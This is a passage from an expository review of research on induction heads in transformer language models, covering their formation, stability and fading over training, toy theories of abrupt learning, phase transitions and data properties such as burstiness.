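Xu tested every head at every sampled checkpoint and compared the strong induction heads at formation with those at the end of training. Formation here means the first checkpoint at which any head passed the test. The comparison uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one of them:

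$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index can be the same whether a head was replaced or the circuit only grew. If heads 1 and 2 are strong at formation and heads 2 and 3 are strong at the end, head 3 has replaced head 1. Only one of the three heads is in both sets, so the index is 1/3. If only head 1 is strong at formation and all three heads are strong at the end, the circuit has grown without losing a head, but the index is still 1/3.

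Xu found an index of 0.33 for Pythia 1B, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. The index stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 with other thresholds for a strong head, from 30 to 100. Despite the similar figures, the models changed in different ways. OLMo kept its original heads and added others, whereas Pythia and OLMoE also lost some of their strongest.

| Head | Selectivity at formation | Selectivity at the end |
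|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, layer 4, head 4 | 172 | 182 |
| OLMo 1B, layer 12, head 8 | 1 | 56 |
| OLMoE, layer 9, head 8 | 25 | 165 |
| OLMoE, layer 7, head 15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE, layer 6, head 1 | 156 | 1 |

A head that stops attending to B might still contribute to the prediction in some other way. To check, Xu removed the heads that lost the pattern and measured how often the model still predicted B. In Pythia 1B, removing them at formation reduced accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. Removing the same heads at the end of training made no meaningful difference (+0.3 points). By then they had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text.

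In OLMoE, removing the heads that had lost the pattern still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end of training, from about 4.8%. The effect depended on what each head had turned into. One had become an attention sink, and removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, no more than chance would explain. The two that had been strongest at formation had become duplicate-token heads. Removing one of them, head 1 in layer 6, led to a drop of 3.1 points.

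Another head in OLMoE was a duplicate-token head throughout and never showed the induction pattern. Removing it caused a drop of 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads from the same layer. A test that measures only attention to B therefore misses heads that induction depends on.

Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier copy of A is itself a step in the circuit. The standard two-head account has no such step, since the induction head finds B's position directly through its key. But Redwood Research found heads that attend to copies of the current token and feed the induction heads' queries. OLMoE's duplicate-token heads may do something similar, though the ablations show only that these heads matter, not how.

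These effects are small and come from models that were poor at the task. Removing random heads can also have large and erratic effects. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, also by Xu, removing one random set of heads from Pythia 1B raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. The later ablations are more credible because Xu compared each result with four to eight random sets. But each model comes from a single training run, and OLMoE was the only one in which induction heads became duplicate-token heads.

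Xu concludes that the induction ability is stable while the heads behind it change. The accuracy figures don't fully support the claim of stability. Removing heads can't lower a model's accuracy below zero, so given the drops measured at formation, Pythia 1B must have scored at least 10.2% then, and OLMoE at least 10.3%. By the end of training they scored about 4% and 5%. Both models kept some ability to do induction but got much worse at this test. The test doesn't measure whether they also got worse at copying in ordinary text.

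A model's induction heads don't always change during training. The 124-million-parameter model in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* had five strong induction heads when its training switched from one collection of web text to another. After 8,000 more steps, the same five were still strong and no others had joined them, so the Jaccard index between the two sets was 1. This is compatible with the results from the larger models, because the switch came late in training, the two collections were similar, and the extra training covered only about half a billion tokens. The heads in Pythia 1B and OLMoE had hundreds or thousands of billions of tokens in which to change.

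Chance also affects which heads take part. The same paper describes training a 51-million-parameter model six times, with different random seeds, on simple stories in which it sometimes had to retrieve a code word mentioned earlier. All six models learned to do this, but the method identified a different set of heads in each. In one model they were all in the first layer, and in another they were in the last two layers.

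### Models grown by copying layers

A head that becomes an induction head late in training has normally developed the pattern itself, but it can also inherit the pattern from a duplicated layer. Some developers save computation by training a shallow model first and then duplicating some of its layers, after which each copy trains independently.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained a model that grew to about 3 billion parameters. They started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated the middle four until the model had 36. They then selected the twelve heads with the highest prefix-matching scores at the end and traced each one back through the duplications.

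The twelve heads came from four heads in the original model. Ten of them came from two heads that already had high scores before the first duplication, at around 6.5 billion tokens. The other two came from heads that started with low scores and developed the pattern later. Because each duplication copied four layers, the model's strong induction heads are spaced at multiples of four layers. An ordinary model that Kapl and colleagues trained on the same data for comparison does not have this regular spacing.

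Prefix-matching scores dropped immediately after the early duplications, so copying didn't preserve the circuit perfectly, but the scores quickly recovered with further training. One of the two early heads kept a high score to the end but fell outside the top twelve, which included three of its copies. Comparing only the early and late lists of heads would wrongly suggest that the model had replaced this head with unrelated ones.

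These results come from one training run of each kind. The regular checkpoints are about 4.7 billion tokens apart, which Kapl and colleagues say is too far to capture the first formation of induction heads. Their study is therefore better evidence about what happens to the heads after they form than about when they form.

### When in-context learning fades

Small models can lose in-context learning altogether. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled images, followed by a ninth whose label the model had to predict. The eight always included other images of the same character as the ninth, so the model could find a match and copy its label, much as an induction head would. Each character also kept the same label throughout training,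 so the model could memorise the labels instead.

The researchers tested which it was doing by giving the characters new labels, 0 or 1, at random in each test sequence, so that the model could find the right answer only from the context. Accuracy on this few-shot test rose to a peak and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

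Making the models deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. Adding characters slowed it, probably because each one appeared less often and the model had more to memorise. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent it, at least for as long as training ran. The researchers suggest that copying from context needs smaller weights than memorising does.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the decline in a model small enough to analyze in detail. It had two layers and no MLPs, and each sequence contained two labelled images followed by the image to classify. At first the model used an ordinary induction circuit. Heads in the first layer copied information about each image into the position of the label after it. Heads in the second layer then found the label that followed a matching image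 and copied it to the output.

Later in training, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. A label's position then no longer held information about the image before it. The second-layer heads attended to the label that the character had always had in training and copied it from wherever it appeared. The right label still had to be in the sequence, but the image beside it no longer mattered. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

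They could follow the change by swapping the two labels in a sequence. The model would give the swapped label if it was learning from context and the original label if it was relying on memory. It used context early in training and memory at the end, with a long period in between when it used both.

To locate the change, Singh and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints. Once the circuit had formed, replacing a checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training hardly changed its behaviour. When they fixed the first layer at a given checkpoint and let the rest of the model continue to change, the behaviour stayed as it was at that checkpoint. The induction heads in the second layer had therefore lasted, but the model used them differently because they were getting different information from the first layer. Xu found the reverse in the larger models, where the induction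 ability outlasted some of the heads.

Since both strategies use the same second layer, learning one can help with the other. On data that could only be solved from context, the small model was stuck for a long time. When the researchers gave it the second layer from the end of their ordinary run, it learned quickly. They summarise the relation between the two strategies in a simplified loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (E_{\text{context}} + \mu)\, E_{\text{memory}} + \alpha\, \lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

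$$E_{\text{context}} = \lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2, \qquad E_{\text{memory}} = \lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2$$

The vectors *b* and *c* stand for the shared second layer, and *a* and *d* for the two things the first layer can do. Stars mark the values to be learned, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The term with α penalises the model for having both *a* and *d*, so it eventually loses one of them. If μ is above zero, a perfect context strategy still leaves some loss, while a perfect memory strategy leaves none. But *d* has 160 entries and *a* only 20, so *d* takes longer to learn. In simulations, *E*<sub>context</sub> falls quickly and then rises again as *d* takes over, much as in the real model.

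If μ is zero, the two strategies are equally good in the end, and the one that the model learns faster should last. To test this, the researchers made the match easier to find by including the exact image that the model had to classify among the labelled ones, instead of another image of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer model, and it showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model for as long as they trained it.

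Kapl and colleagues saw a similar rise and decline in their experiments with handwritten characters. Their grown models retained more in-context learning than ordinary models of the same final depth, but memorised fewer labels.

None of this shows that large language models lose in-context learning. Singh and colleagues didn't test any in 2023, though they got the same decline when they replaced the images with token codes from LLaMA, a family of language models. They suggest that ordinary text may delay the decline because it contains many different words, most of them rare.

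The language models that Kapl and colleagues trained got better at few-shot tasks during training, but their in-context-learning score fell. This score measures how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones, and Olsson and colleagues had reported that it stayed constant. In Kapl and colleagues' models, it fell because predictions improved more at early positions than at late ones, so the drop doesn't mean that the models became worse at using context.

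## Why does it form suddenly?

The parts of an induction circuit help the model little until they all work at least partly. A previous-token head can write "the token before was A" into a position, but this doesn't help with copying unless a later head reads it. The later head can't learn to match on that information until some of it is there. Finding the right position doesn't help either if the head then raises the wrong token's probability. Early in training, improving one part hardly lowers the loss, so each part improves very slowly. Once all the parts work a little, improving one means that improvements to the others lower the loss more, so they all improve quickly together.

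A toy example illustrates this, though it isn't a model of a transformer. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the strengths of three parts, where 0 means absent and 1 means perfect, and suppose that only their product matters:

$$L = \frac{(1 - abc)^2}{2}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

The second equation describes gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which each number moves continuously in the direction that lowers the loss. The equations for *b* and *c* have the same form. If all three numbers start at 0.1, each grows at a rate of about 0.01 at first and about 0.22 by the time they reach 0.5. The loss takes about 8.1 units of time to fall from 0.50 to 0.38, and only about 1.4 more to reach 0.04.

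The length of the plateau depends on the starting values and on how many parts are still missing. The table shows what happens if some parts start out perfect.

| Parts left to learn | Time until the loss is 0.38, starting at 0.1 | The same, starting at 0.05 | Further time until the loss is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 8.1 | 18.1 | 1.4 |
| Two | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| One | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1.1 |

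With only one part left, the loss falls exponentially from the start, with no plateau. With three parts, halving the starting values makes the plateau more than twice as long, but the loss then drops just as fast as before.

If all three parts start at exactly zero, training never changes them. This starting point is a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Raising every part from zero to a small value ε lowers the loss by about ε³ when there are three parts and by about ε² when there are two. For ε = 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.001 with three parts and 0.01 with two. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* includes a proof that the same saddle exists when *a*, *b* and *c* are vectors.

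### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

The same paper tests whether a real induction circuit behaves like this. The model has eight heads in each layer, and its task is nearly the same as in Singh and colleagues' later two-layer study. It sees two labelled characters and then has to classify another one. But here the labels come from a set of five and change at random between sequences, so the model can't memorise them. Accuracy stays at about 50% for a long time, because the model first learns only to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, and then jumps to 99.99%.

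To find out what causes the jump, the researchers replaced some of the model's intermediate results with ideal ones throughout training and let the model learn the rest, a method they call clamping. They divided the circuit into three parts: attending to the previous token and copying it forward in the first layer, matching queries with keys in a second-layer head, and copying the label from that head to the output.

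| What the researchers supplied | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention only | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying to the output | Close to exponential |
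| The first layer and matching | Smoothly exponential |

As in the toy example, the plateau disappears when only one part is left to learn. These experiments suggest that copying to the output is a third part and contributes to the delay. Earlier explanations had focused on how the heads find the right position and had treated copying as easy. In further runs, using more characters slowed the learning of the match but not of the copying, and using more labels slowed the copying but not the match, which supports treating the two as separate parts.

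But the parts aren't fully independent. When the researchers removed the first-layer heads' output but kept the second layer's attention unchanged, accuracy fell to 55%, so some first-layer heads must help determine what the second layer copies as well as which tokens it attends to. This may be why learning became much slower when the researchers forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token.

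Clamping also takes more than inserting a finished component, because a first layer from another training run may write its information in directions that the new second layer doesn't read. The researchers found that learning was far quicker with a trained first layer from the same starting weights than with one from different starting weights. They avoided the problem by supplying intermediate results instead of weights, but this kept the first layer's output separate from the original token codes, which made the remaining task a bit easier than usual.

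Studying checkpoints from an ordinary run is simpler but can be misleading. In the toy example, if we set *b* and *c* to 1 at each checkpoint and calculated the loss, we would still see a plateau and a drop, because *a* has only reached 0.2 after five units of time. Yet *a* learns smoothly if the other two are perfect from the start. The researchers saw the same thing in their trained model: copying to the output seemed to appear suddenly at the checkpoints, but it developed smoothly when they supplied everything else. So a sudden rise in one head's score doesn't mean that the head was hard to learn, since other parts may have held it back.

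The number of heads also affects when the drop happens. Any one of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task with the other seven switched off, but the drop came later than in the full model. The extra heads sped up training even though the finished model hardly needed them.

### Do simpler solutions help or get in the way?

Before the circuit forms, a model usually finds some easier way to lower the loss. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) presents evidence that this can help the circuit form. Its model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP classifier. The model sees eight items, each followed by one of 32 possible labels, and then has to label another item. It first learns to guess one of the eight labels in the sequence, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The first layer still spreads its attention evenly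 during this phase, and induction then appears abruptly.

Reddy describes the process with three numbers, which we can call *p*, *m* and *s*. They stand for the strength of previous-token attention in the first layer, of matching in the second, and of the classifier's response to the label it receives. For *N* pairs and *K* possible labels, the loss is:

$$L = \ln\left[1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (K-N)\,e^{-z'}\right]$$

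$$z = s\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad z' = s\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}$$

The first layer's strength *p* affects the loss only through *y*, and *y* affects the loss only through *z* and *z′*. When *p*, *m* and *s* are all zero, changing *p* or *m* alone doesn't change the loss. The slope of the loss in the direction of *s* is −(*K* − *N*)/(*K*(2*N* + 1)), or about −0.044 for this task. So *s* grows first, but slowly. Once *s* is large enough, better attention starts to lower the loss, and *p* and *m* rise quickly. Reddy describes the loss at this point as falling off a cliff.

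If every possible label appears in every sequence, then *K* equals *N*, the slope is zero and guessing a label from the sequence doesn't help. When Reddy tried this with eight labels, only two of six runs learned induction, and the other four settled on a worse solution. The early guessing therefore seems to help the model learn induction. The jump still occurred when Reddy removed the second layer's ability to prefer labels over items in a simplified model, so that preference isn't necessary.

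Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, came to the opposite conclusion on a different task. They trained two-layer models on sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one, and drew new probabilities for every sequence. Most of their experiments used only two or three different tokens. Take this sequence:

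> A B A B A A B A

A model that ignores the context would give B a probability of 1/2. Three of the eight tokens are B, so a model that counts single tokens would give it about 3/8. The best approach is to count what followed A earlier, which was B three times and A once. With a standard correction for small counts, this gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. An induction head that averages over all the earlier matches can compute this.

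The models soon moved from assigning equal probabilities to counting single tokens, continued that way for a long time, and then switched rapidly to counting pairs. Models with three heads per layer went through four stages when trained on sequences in which the next token depends on the previous two.

To see whether the intermediate stage helped, Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that single-token counts carried no information. The models then learned to count pairs much faster, even when the researchers tested them on the original kind of data. This suggests that the simpler solution had delayed the better one.

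Edelman and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified model that they could analyse mathematically. The first training step moves the second layer towards correct matching, but it mostly pushes the first layer to attend to the current token instead of the previous one. If the second layer is still close to uniform, this produces the single-token solution. The first layer gets a clear signal to look one token back only after the second layer has improved. The first layer also develops a tendency to look back three or five tokens, which doesn't help with this task, and the researchers found the same odd-numbered pattern in their trained transformers.

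The two studies probably differ because the simpler solutions train different parts of the model, which can either help the induction circuit form or hinder it. Guessing a label from the sequence improves the classifier, which induction also needs. Counting single tokens trains the first layer to behave in a way that later has to be unlearned.

### Which part grows first?

*Birth of a Transformer* treats weight matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors. To make the vector *u*<sub>1</sub> retrieve *v*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> retrieve *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on, we can add up their outer products:

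$$W = \sum_i v_i\, u_i^\top, \qquad W u_k \approx v_k$$

This works if the vectors *u<sub>i</sub>* have length one and are nearly at right angles to one another, as random vectors with many dimensions are. The circuit needs three such memories. One links each position to the position before it, one links each token to the previous-token head's version of it, and one links the token that the induction head reads to the right output.

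The researchers trained a simplified two-layer model on sequences of characters that mostly followed the statistics of Shakespeare's text. In each sequence, though, they chose a few trigger characters and made the same randomly chosen character follow each trigger every time it appeared. They froze different matrices for the first 300 steps to see what the model could learn without them. The attention matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen, but the output matrix could learn its associations even when attention was almost uniform. This is possible because if a trigger has appeared before, the character that followed it is already in the text, so even an average over the whole text contains a little more of the right answer than usual.

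Matching in the second layer was then easier to learn before previous-token attention than after it, though learning both together worked better still. The researchers also prove that three gradient steps can build the circuit in a simplified setting, starting with the output, then the match, and finally the previous-token head. Each step updates only one matrix, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary training has to follow this order.

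In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of a model at once. The model has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output. Each layer puts its results in a separate part of each position's vector instead of adding them to what is already there. The input consists of *N* items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again, whose label the model has to output. Items and labels are random vectors of *D* numbers, new in every sequence. Each item also has a random position code, and its label has the same code with the two halves swapped, so the first layer can learn to connect them.

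This model has 28*D*² weights, or 114,688 if *D* is 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can change them in only 19 independent ways, however large *D* is. They assume that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotated or reflected data are as likely as the original data.

The proof relies on this symmetry. Applying the same rotation *E* to every item and label leaves the data as likely as before, so the average gradient must also stay the same. The rotation turns each *D*-by-*D* block *G* of the gradient that connects items or labels with one another into *EGE*<sup>⊤</sup>, so *G* must equal *EGE*<sup>⊤</sup>. Only multiples of the identity matrix stay the same under every rotation and reflection, so a single number describes each of these blocks. A block that connects position codes can also include a multiple of the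 matrix that swaps their halves, so it needs two numbers. Blocks that mix content with positions stay at zero. This leaves 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output. Since the weights start at zero, every step keeps them in this form. Weights from ordinary training on random samples also had this structure.

Nothing in the proof says that these 19 numbers must form an induction circuit. In the experiments, however, only three of them became large:

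- α makes each label attend to the item before it in the first layer.
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches it in the second layer.
- γ passes what the second layer found to the output.

These three are exactly what induction needs. When Muşat and colleagues kept the other 16 at zero, the loss fell in nearly the same way, but slightly sooner.

They then proved in what order the three numbers grow. This second proof allows only α, β and γ to change. It also requires all the input vectors to have length one and be at right angles to one another, and the final item to be a repeat of the last one in the list. If *T* is the time at which a number first passes 1/2, then:

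$$T_\gamma < T_\beta < T_\alpha, \qquad T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

The circuit is complete when α passes 1/2. Θ(*N*²) means that for large *N* the time grows roughly in proportion to *N*², so doubling the number of pairs makes the circuit take about four times as long to form.

The output γ is learned first because untrained attention already returns the average of everything in the sequence. The right label makes up 1/(2*N* + 1) of this average, which is enough to train γ. Under the assumptions of the second proof, the best value of γ for eight pairs at this stage is 17/19, which lowers the loss by only 1/19, or about 5%. The output part can therefore be almost fully trained while the loss is still close to its starting value.

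β comes next. Even before the first layer has learned anything, each label's average contains more of the item just before it than any later label's average does. The second layer can start matching on this difference. The signal is weak because a longer sequence dilutes it in both layers, which produces the factor of *N*². Once β and γ work, α gets a strong signal and grows quickly.

### Is it a phase transition?

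In statistical physics, a phase transition is a point at which a system's state changes abruptly or starts to change as a condition such as temperature varies. In a first-order transition the state jumps, as when water boils. In a second-order transition it changes continuously but starts changing at a definite point, as when iron becomes magnetic on cooling. A change without such a point is a crossover, even if it is fairly rapid. Physicists describe the state with one or more numbers called order parameters.

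In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), Lavie, Fischer and colleagues looked for transitions of this kind in the copying done by a previous-token head. They trained a model with one attention layer to output the previous token at every position of a random sequence. This setup leaves out the matching step and the second layer, and it supervises the copying step directly, which language model training doesn't do.

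They also varied the amount of training data instead of following a model through time. For each number of training sequences, their theory gives the attention pattern that is most probable, considering both the data and a preference for small weights. They write the pattern for sequences of length *n* as a mixture:

$$G = c_{\text{uniform}}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{n} + c_{\text{copy}}\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{n}}$$

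Every entry of the matrix **1** is 1. The entries of *S* are 1 where a position attends to the one before it and 0 elsewhere. The coefficients *c*<sub>uniform</sub> and *c*<sub>copy</sub> are the two order parameters.

With ordinary softmax attention, the weights must sum to one, so more copying means less uniform attention. The theory then has two competing solutions, one close to uniform attention and the other close to perfect copying. As the training data grows, the copying solution improves relative to the uniform one. The two are equally good at about 300 training sequences. Beyond that, the most probable pattern jumps from near-uniform attention to near-perfect copying in a first-order transition, and the loss drops sharply at the same point.

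The researchers compared this with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. With very little data, the attention layer contributes nothing. With more data, uniform attention grows continuously from zero, which is a second-order transition. The theory predicts this at about 23 sequences, but the paper reports about 100 for its experiments. Copying takes over gradually, in a crossover somewhere between 300 and 400 sequences.

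A symmetry in the linear model explains why the gradual change is not a second transition. Reversing the signs of both order parameters gives an equally good solution, and training must settle on one of the two. It does so when uniform attention appears, which leaves no symmetry to break when copying develops later.

Networks trained in the usual way closely matched the theory. Some networks with linear attention got stuck in worse solutions and were left out of the published comparison, but every softmax network reached the best solution. The amount of data needed for copying also fits the predictions, growing roughly as *n* ln²*n* with softmax attention and as *n*<sup>3/2</sup> with linear attention.

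Lavie and colleagues point out that the time laws of Muşat and colleagues can't show whether a true transition happens, because a gradual change can also have a precise time scale. Lavie and colleagues' own theory compares the best solutions for different amounts of data, but it doesn't describe how a single model moves from one solution to the other during training.

Their claim that a first-order transition gives no warning concerns the most probable attention pattern as data are added. A training run, however, changes the weights in small steps and passes through intermediate values. In the models of Reddy and of Muşat and colleagues, the output part grows while the loss is still on its plateau, so someone who measured it could tell, before the loss fell, that the circuit was forming.

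### Do the theories fit language models?

At first sight, theory and observation disagree about the order in which the circuit's parts form. In the theory of Muşat and colleagues, previous-token attention forms last, but Li found that it formed first in two Pythia models, before matching and before any advantage on repeated sequences.

The most likely reason is that a previous-token head has other uses in ordinary text. After "front" alone, many words are possible, but after "in front" the next word is very often "of". A head that attends to the previous token can help with such predictions long before any induction head exists. In Muşat and colleagues' task, only the final label counts, so previous-token attention is useless except as part of the circuit. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* found that first-layer heads contributed directly to the output before the drop in loss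 but hardly did afterwards, which hints at such an early use.

Previous-token attention is also easier to learn in Pythia because the distance between tokens is built into its attention. In the theoretical model, the position codes are random in every sequence, and the first layer has to learn how they are related.

The theory might still be right about the output part in Pythia, because Li didn't measure when that part formed. Elhage and colleagues found many copying heads in one-layer models, which suggests that copying to the output is useful even without induction. It could therefore have developed early in Pythia as well.

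The Pythia results show that the order isn't a general law, but they don't refute the idea that the parts hold one another back. Even with the previous-token head in place, the match and the output still depend on each other, and two missing parts are enough to produce a short plateau and then a rapid drop in the loss. The clamping experiments are the best evidence for this, because the loss still dropped suddenly when the researchers supplied the entire first layer.

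*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* reports a third result, from a synthetic task. Previous-token and induction scores were both negligible at step 120 and both high by step 200, when the loss had dropped. The timing was similar for architectures based on GPT-2 and Llama 3. These two snapshots are too far apart to show whether the two kinds of head developed together or one shortly after the other.

If the circuit works like a product, removing any one part should remove most of the ability. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* provides some support for this. Pythia 1B had a weak ability to continue synthetic repeats, and removing either its strongest induction heads or its previous-token heads ended that ability, though the two groups share no heads. But dependence in a finished model doesn't show how the parts influenced each other during training.

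The stages that Edelman and colleagues saw also have a rough parallel in language models. Barez and colleagues describe early checkpoints as relying on token frequencies and getting no benefit from an earlier A B. But these are mostly frequencies in the language as a whole, not counts from the current text, so it is unclear whether relying on them delays induction in the same way.

A more direct test would be to clamp parts of the circuit while training a language model. The existing experiments used a model so small that a full run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. The researchers estimate that each clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as measuring a checkpoint, but they think the method could still be practical because clamped models learn faster.

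### Does the suddenness come from the measure?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many abilities only seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of how researchers score them. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the model's chance of getting each one right rises steadily. The model completes the task about 0.1% of the time when that chance is 50%, about 11% when it is 80%, and about 60% when it is 95%. Researchers who count only perfect answers would see a jump, although the model's predictions improved gradually.

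Others have found that changing the measure doesn't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance improved only after the models' training loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the squared error of the probabilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that runs with different random seeds can fall into two separate groups, a pattern that smoother measures also don't remove. In Reddy's experiment with eight labels, for example, two runs learned induction and four didn't.

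Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies less to the evidence for induction heads than it would to a benchmark score. Prefix matching, the loss on individual tokens and the difference between early and late loss are all continuous measures, and Olsson and colleagues saw them all change in the same window of training. These changes don't establish a phase transition in the physical sense, because, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes, an S-shaped performance curve can have other causes.

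Prefix matching can rise steeply even when the attention scores behind it grow at a constant rate. If there are 2,048 positions and all the other scores are 0, a match with a score of 5 gets only 7% of the attention, but a match with a score of 10 gets 91%. The steep rise would be a real change in the head's behavior, because the head copies according to its attention weights, not its raw scores.

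How sudden the change looks also depends on the time scale. Olsson and colleagues' window is a very small part of a large model's training, but the amount of text the model has seen doubles during it. On a logarithmic time axis, the change looks much more gradual.

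## What in the training data brings it about?

An induction head lowers the loss only where a token repeats and is followed by the same token as before. In text without repetition, the head has nothing to copy. If tokens repeat but are usually followed by a different token, copying often makes the prediction worse. The head also adds little where the model can predict the next token from general patterns in the training data. For example, a model trained on English can predict "of" after "in front" without an earlier "in front of" to copy from.

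A simple calculation shows how much repetition is worth. Let *f* be the share of tokens that have already appeared in the text, and *r* the probability that such a token has the same successor as before. Let *p* be the probability that a model without induction gives to this successor. If induction lets the model raise this to the true value *r* and scale its other predictions down to fit, the average loss per token falls by:

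$$f\left[\,r \ln\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}\,\right]$$

Suppose *p* is 0.01. If 10% of tokens are repeats and 90% of those are followed by the same token as before, the loss falls by 0.38 nats. If 90% of tokens are repeats but only 10% of those are followed by the same token as before, it falls by 0.13 nats. In both cases 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair, but the loss falls about three times as much when the repeats are reliable.

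### Bursts and rare items

Research on which properties of the data matter began with *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). The paper introduced the handwritten-character task that Singh and colleagues later used to show that in-context learning can fade. A model can solve the task by memorising each character's label or by copying the label from the eight labelled images in the sequence.

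Some of the training sequences were bursty: the character the model had to label appeared three times among the eight images. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed just by giving the most common label. In the other sequences, all the images were random. Chan and colleagues measured few-shot learning on characters the model had never seen, with randomly assigned labels. Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences learned better from context and memorised less.

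Burstiness alone wasn't enough. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each character rarer and its label harder to memorise. More varied images of each character also helped. They made the task harder overall, but they hindered memorising more than they hindered learning from context.

All the characters in these experiments were equally common, and no model was good at both kinds of learning. Word frequencies, however, roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the *x*th most common word is proportional to 1/*x*<sup>α</sup>, with α close to 1. When Chan and colleagues varied α for their characters, the models learned only from context at α = 0 and did not do so at large values. With α = 1, they memorised the ten most common characters and still learned from context. The best value may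 differ in other training set-ups.

Chan and colleagues tested how well the models learned from context and how well they memorised, but didn't look for induction heads inside them. Reddy reproduced these effects of the data in the small model in which an induction circuit forms abruptly, which links the effects to induction heads.

### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues studied the same question with language models trained on ordinary text. They varied the batch size (the number of sequences in each training step) and the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence). To find when the heads formed, they took the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each checkpoint and fitted three connected straight lines to the curve. They treated the first bend, where the score starts to rise, as the point of formation.

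The results from 35 models, with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, fit a simple equation:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

*U* is the number of training steps before the heads start to form, *B* is the batch size and *C* is the context size. The number of parameters made no significant difference. The table shows the equation worked out for one of the small models and for the settings of the Pythia models.

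| | Small model | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size *B* | 16 | 1,024 |
| Context size *C* | 256 | 2,048 |
| *B*<sup>0.37</sup> × *C*<sup>0.62</sup> | 2.79 × 31.1 ≈ 87 | 13.0 × 113 ≈ 1,470 |
| Predicted steps (574,000 divided by the line above) | 6,600 | 390 |
| Tokens per step | 4,096 | 2.1 million |
| Predicted tokens | 27 million | 0.82 billion |

The small model, trained three times with different seeds, started to form induction heads after about 6,700 steps on average. The equation predicts only when the rise starts, so its prediction for Pythia fits reasonably well with Li's finding that prefix matching developed between 1 and 4 billion tokens.

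Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before induction heads form by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%. Doubling the context size reduces the steps by about 35% but increases the tokens by about 30%. The token count at which they form therefore means little without the training settings. In the table, the heads form after 30 times as much text in one case as in the other.

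Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This overstates the equation's accuracy, because both counts include the batch size and context size as factors. Predictions for models left out of the fit are a better guide, and these explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. The exponents are also uncertain. When the researchers fitted the equation to six settings with three seeds each, the exponent for batch size averaged 0.47 instead of 0.37.

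Longer contexts make the circuit form earlier in ordinary text, but Muşat and colleagues found that longer sequences delay it in their task. Each of their sequences contains exactly one match, so a longer sequence only adds wrong places to look. In ordinary text, a longer context also contains more repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens to learn from at each step. These advantages may eventually run out, as Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that very long contexts delayed the heads at a batch size of 128. If so, the equation would not apply to such settings.

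### How much repetition is enough?

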